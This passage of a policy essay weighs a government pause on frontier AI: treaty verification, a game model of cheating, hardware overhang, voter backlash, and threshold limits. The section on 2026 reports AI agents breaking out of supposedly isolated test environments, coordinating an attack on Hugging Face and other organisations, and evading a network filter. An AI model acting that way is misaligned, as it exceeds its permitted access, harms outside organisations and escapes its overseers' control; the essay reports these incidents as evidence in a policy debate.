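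Other proposals try to make verification cheaper. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include PauseAI's founder, proposes restricting access to computing power. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies and check that the other was doing the same. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

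Cheating would get easier as the pause went on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop, with one six months behind the other. If the trailing country cheats at the start, it needs twelve months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, it would need only 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The other country would therefore have less time to notice and respond.

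In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and cheating without being caught 3.2. If inspectors find cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, a country that needs *w* months to catch up faces this chance of discovery:

1 − e^(−mw)

A country gains 2.2 over a race by cheating successfully and 1.5 by keeping the agreement. Cheating therefore stops being the better choice once *mw* reaches ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.38, which is a 32 per cent chance of discovery. Fairly light inspection is enough when catching up takes twelve months. When catching up takes less than 6.9 months, the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. This happens in month 19, so a two-year pause would break down five months early. Verified safety research by both countries extends the limit to month 25, while doubling the cost of inspection rules out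 an agreement from the start. Gan chose these values for illustration, so the exact month means little, but a treaty that lets chips accumulate will need stricter inspection each year.

### If other countries carry on

The usual objection to a pause by one country is that development would move elsewhere. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They think an American pause might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the two countries alone might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Gan's estimate of twelve months is longer because the follower in that model gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project likewise argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and less to steal.

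Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping foreign companies from copying American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, but a longer lead would make a pause safer as well as a race easier to win.

Chinese competition is a more serious problem for a party in office than the fall in share prices. On Scher's or Gan's figures, a Chinese company would have drawn level or moved ahead by the end of a two-year American pause. Opponents could then tell voters who had lost money, with some justice, that they had lost it for nothing. A treaty would help, but a party cannot promise one. The Washington conference of 1921–22 agreed limits on warships in about three months, but the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons took nine years. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026)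 offers some hope, arguing that a moratorium serves a country's own interests once the expected harm from losing control of AI is high enough, though the other government would have to believe that too.

### If the next government repeals it

Governments can leave treaties as well as repeal laws. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set criteria for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most let members withdraw, as the United States did in 2002 when it left the treaty limiting missile defences after thirty years.

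Critics argue that repeal could leave everyone worse off than if the pause had never happened. Chips would improve during the pause, so companies could suddenly train much larger systems when it ended. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* rejects this argument and reports no technology that had behaved this way. A later comment on the post identified one partial exception, the American navy between the world wars, when treaties limited warships. A reader of AI Impacts suggested that most technologies are held back by a lack of research, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

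In Gan's model of a single company, catching up after a pause cancels about half of the time gained. Computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so the company resumes with more than it had when it stopped. By Gan's formula, a one-year pause at the start of the 18-month scenario delays the final stage by only about five months, and a two-year pause delays it by a little over a year.

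But that assumes companies keep buying chips at the same rate while nobody is allowed to train larger models. If semiconductor companies lost half their value, they would probably build fewer factories. Chips ordered earlier would still arrive, and a short pause with a fixed end would give companies a reason to keep buying. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the time to prepare. A longer pause, or one without a fixed end, might therefore leave a smaller stockpile of chips.

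A rapid catch-up is not necessarily more dangerous. Gan finds that an early one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing from it, because the world spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous systems. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because a dangerous system is already in use while the world waits. People who worry about a sudden jump reject the assumption behind these results, that the danger of an advance depends on its size and not its speed.

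Governments could also end a pause gradually. Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out when development would be safe, after which members raise the limit in stages. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, if the agreement collapsed, countries would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it, perhaps with switches that the rival controlled. This would deal with the stockpile, but few American politicians would want to defend giving China a switch for American data centres.

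Even a pause that the next government repealed might have reduced the danger. In Gan's model of two countries, a one-year pause by both, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent. With a two-year pause, the chance is either 7 or 79 per cent, depending on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes. These estimates are too sensitive to one assumption to base a vote on, but they show why advocates might accept losing office in exchange for a pause. The party's reputation would suffer most if companies resumed and AI turned out to be harmless, and the party would then deserve some of the criticism.

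### Is AI already getting the blame?

The events of 2026 brought the public blame that Kaczynski advised waiting for somewhat closer. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent testing organisation, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

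Politicians blamed the companies, and the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission opened investigations. That may be enough for a pause party, which needs voters to distrust AI developers, not technology in general. But the break-ins hurt very few voters. People complain more about jobs and electricity bills, and a two-year ceiling would do little about either, since existing systems would go on replacing workers and using power. A party that won on those complaints could disappoint its supporters even if the ceiling caused no hardship.

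Polls have favoured a pause, though the most direct ones date from 2023. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a finding that about 60 per cent of people supported the 2023 call for a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found 51 per cent of Americans in favour and 25 per cent against that year. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the call, reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Respondents did not have to weigh a pause against their pensions or a Chinese lead in AI. Support would probably fall if they did, and Wlezien's thermostat model predicts that demand for restriction would fall further once a pause was in force.

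The companies have briefly paused some of their own work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI announced a much broader halt to training and other work in which its most capable models could use tools. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

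These halts are evidence that a company can stop training without disrupting its customers, which is one part of the case for a ceiling. They are weak evidence of how voters would treat a government. Each company chose its own halt, could end it at any time, and got some credit for caution. Competitors kept working, so the halts did not test enforcement. Investors also expected training to resume. Within days of OpenAI's broadest halt, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. A government's pause would last longer and cover companies that objected to it, giving them strong reason to campaign against the people responsible.

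### The case for a pause, for limits and for neither

Opponents can argue that a pause has doubtful benefits, would certainly delay medicines and economic growth, and might hand the lead to a government that cares less about safety. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty could create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think an uncontrolled race would create more. In Gan's model, a rule that slows development even raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because people spend longer living with each risky system. Opponents can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still reject a pause if they doubt that the extra time would make it safer.

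Advocates can reply that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be very valuable. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the economist Charles Jones starts from the $10 million at which the American government generally values a life. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or about $34 trillion for the whole population. Bayesian Investor puts the loss in share values after a year at $12.7 trillion. A pause that removed about 0.4 percentage points of extinction risk would offset that loss, even counting only American lives. Share values are a poor measure of what a society loses, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimated loss were far too low, provided the pause reduced the risk by a few percentage points. The calculation also explains why Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, can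 tell Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" while asking for a pause.

Supporters of limits would rather keep most of AI's benefits and stop development only when there is a specific reason. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for AI that automates AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as making existing AI more useful. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* adds transparency rules, stronger defences against AI-driven disruption, and diplomacy that keeps an agreement possible. Under these measures, hardly any voters would lose anything they already had, and the government would train the inspectors a later pause would need.

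Limits work only if the threshold comes early enough. *AI breakout time* points out that AI speeds up AI research, so the closer the threshold is to the danger, the less time there is to stop somebody who ignores it. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the climb to superhuman AI takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A government that waited for a model to fail the test before writing the rule would finish long after AI had become superhuman.
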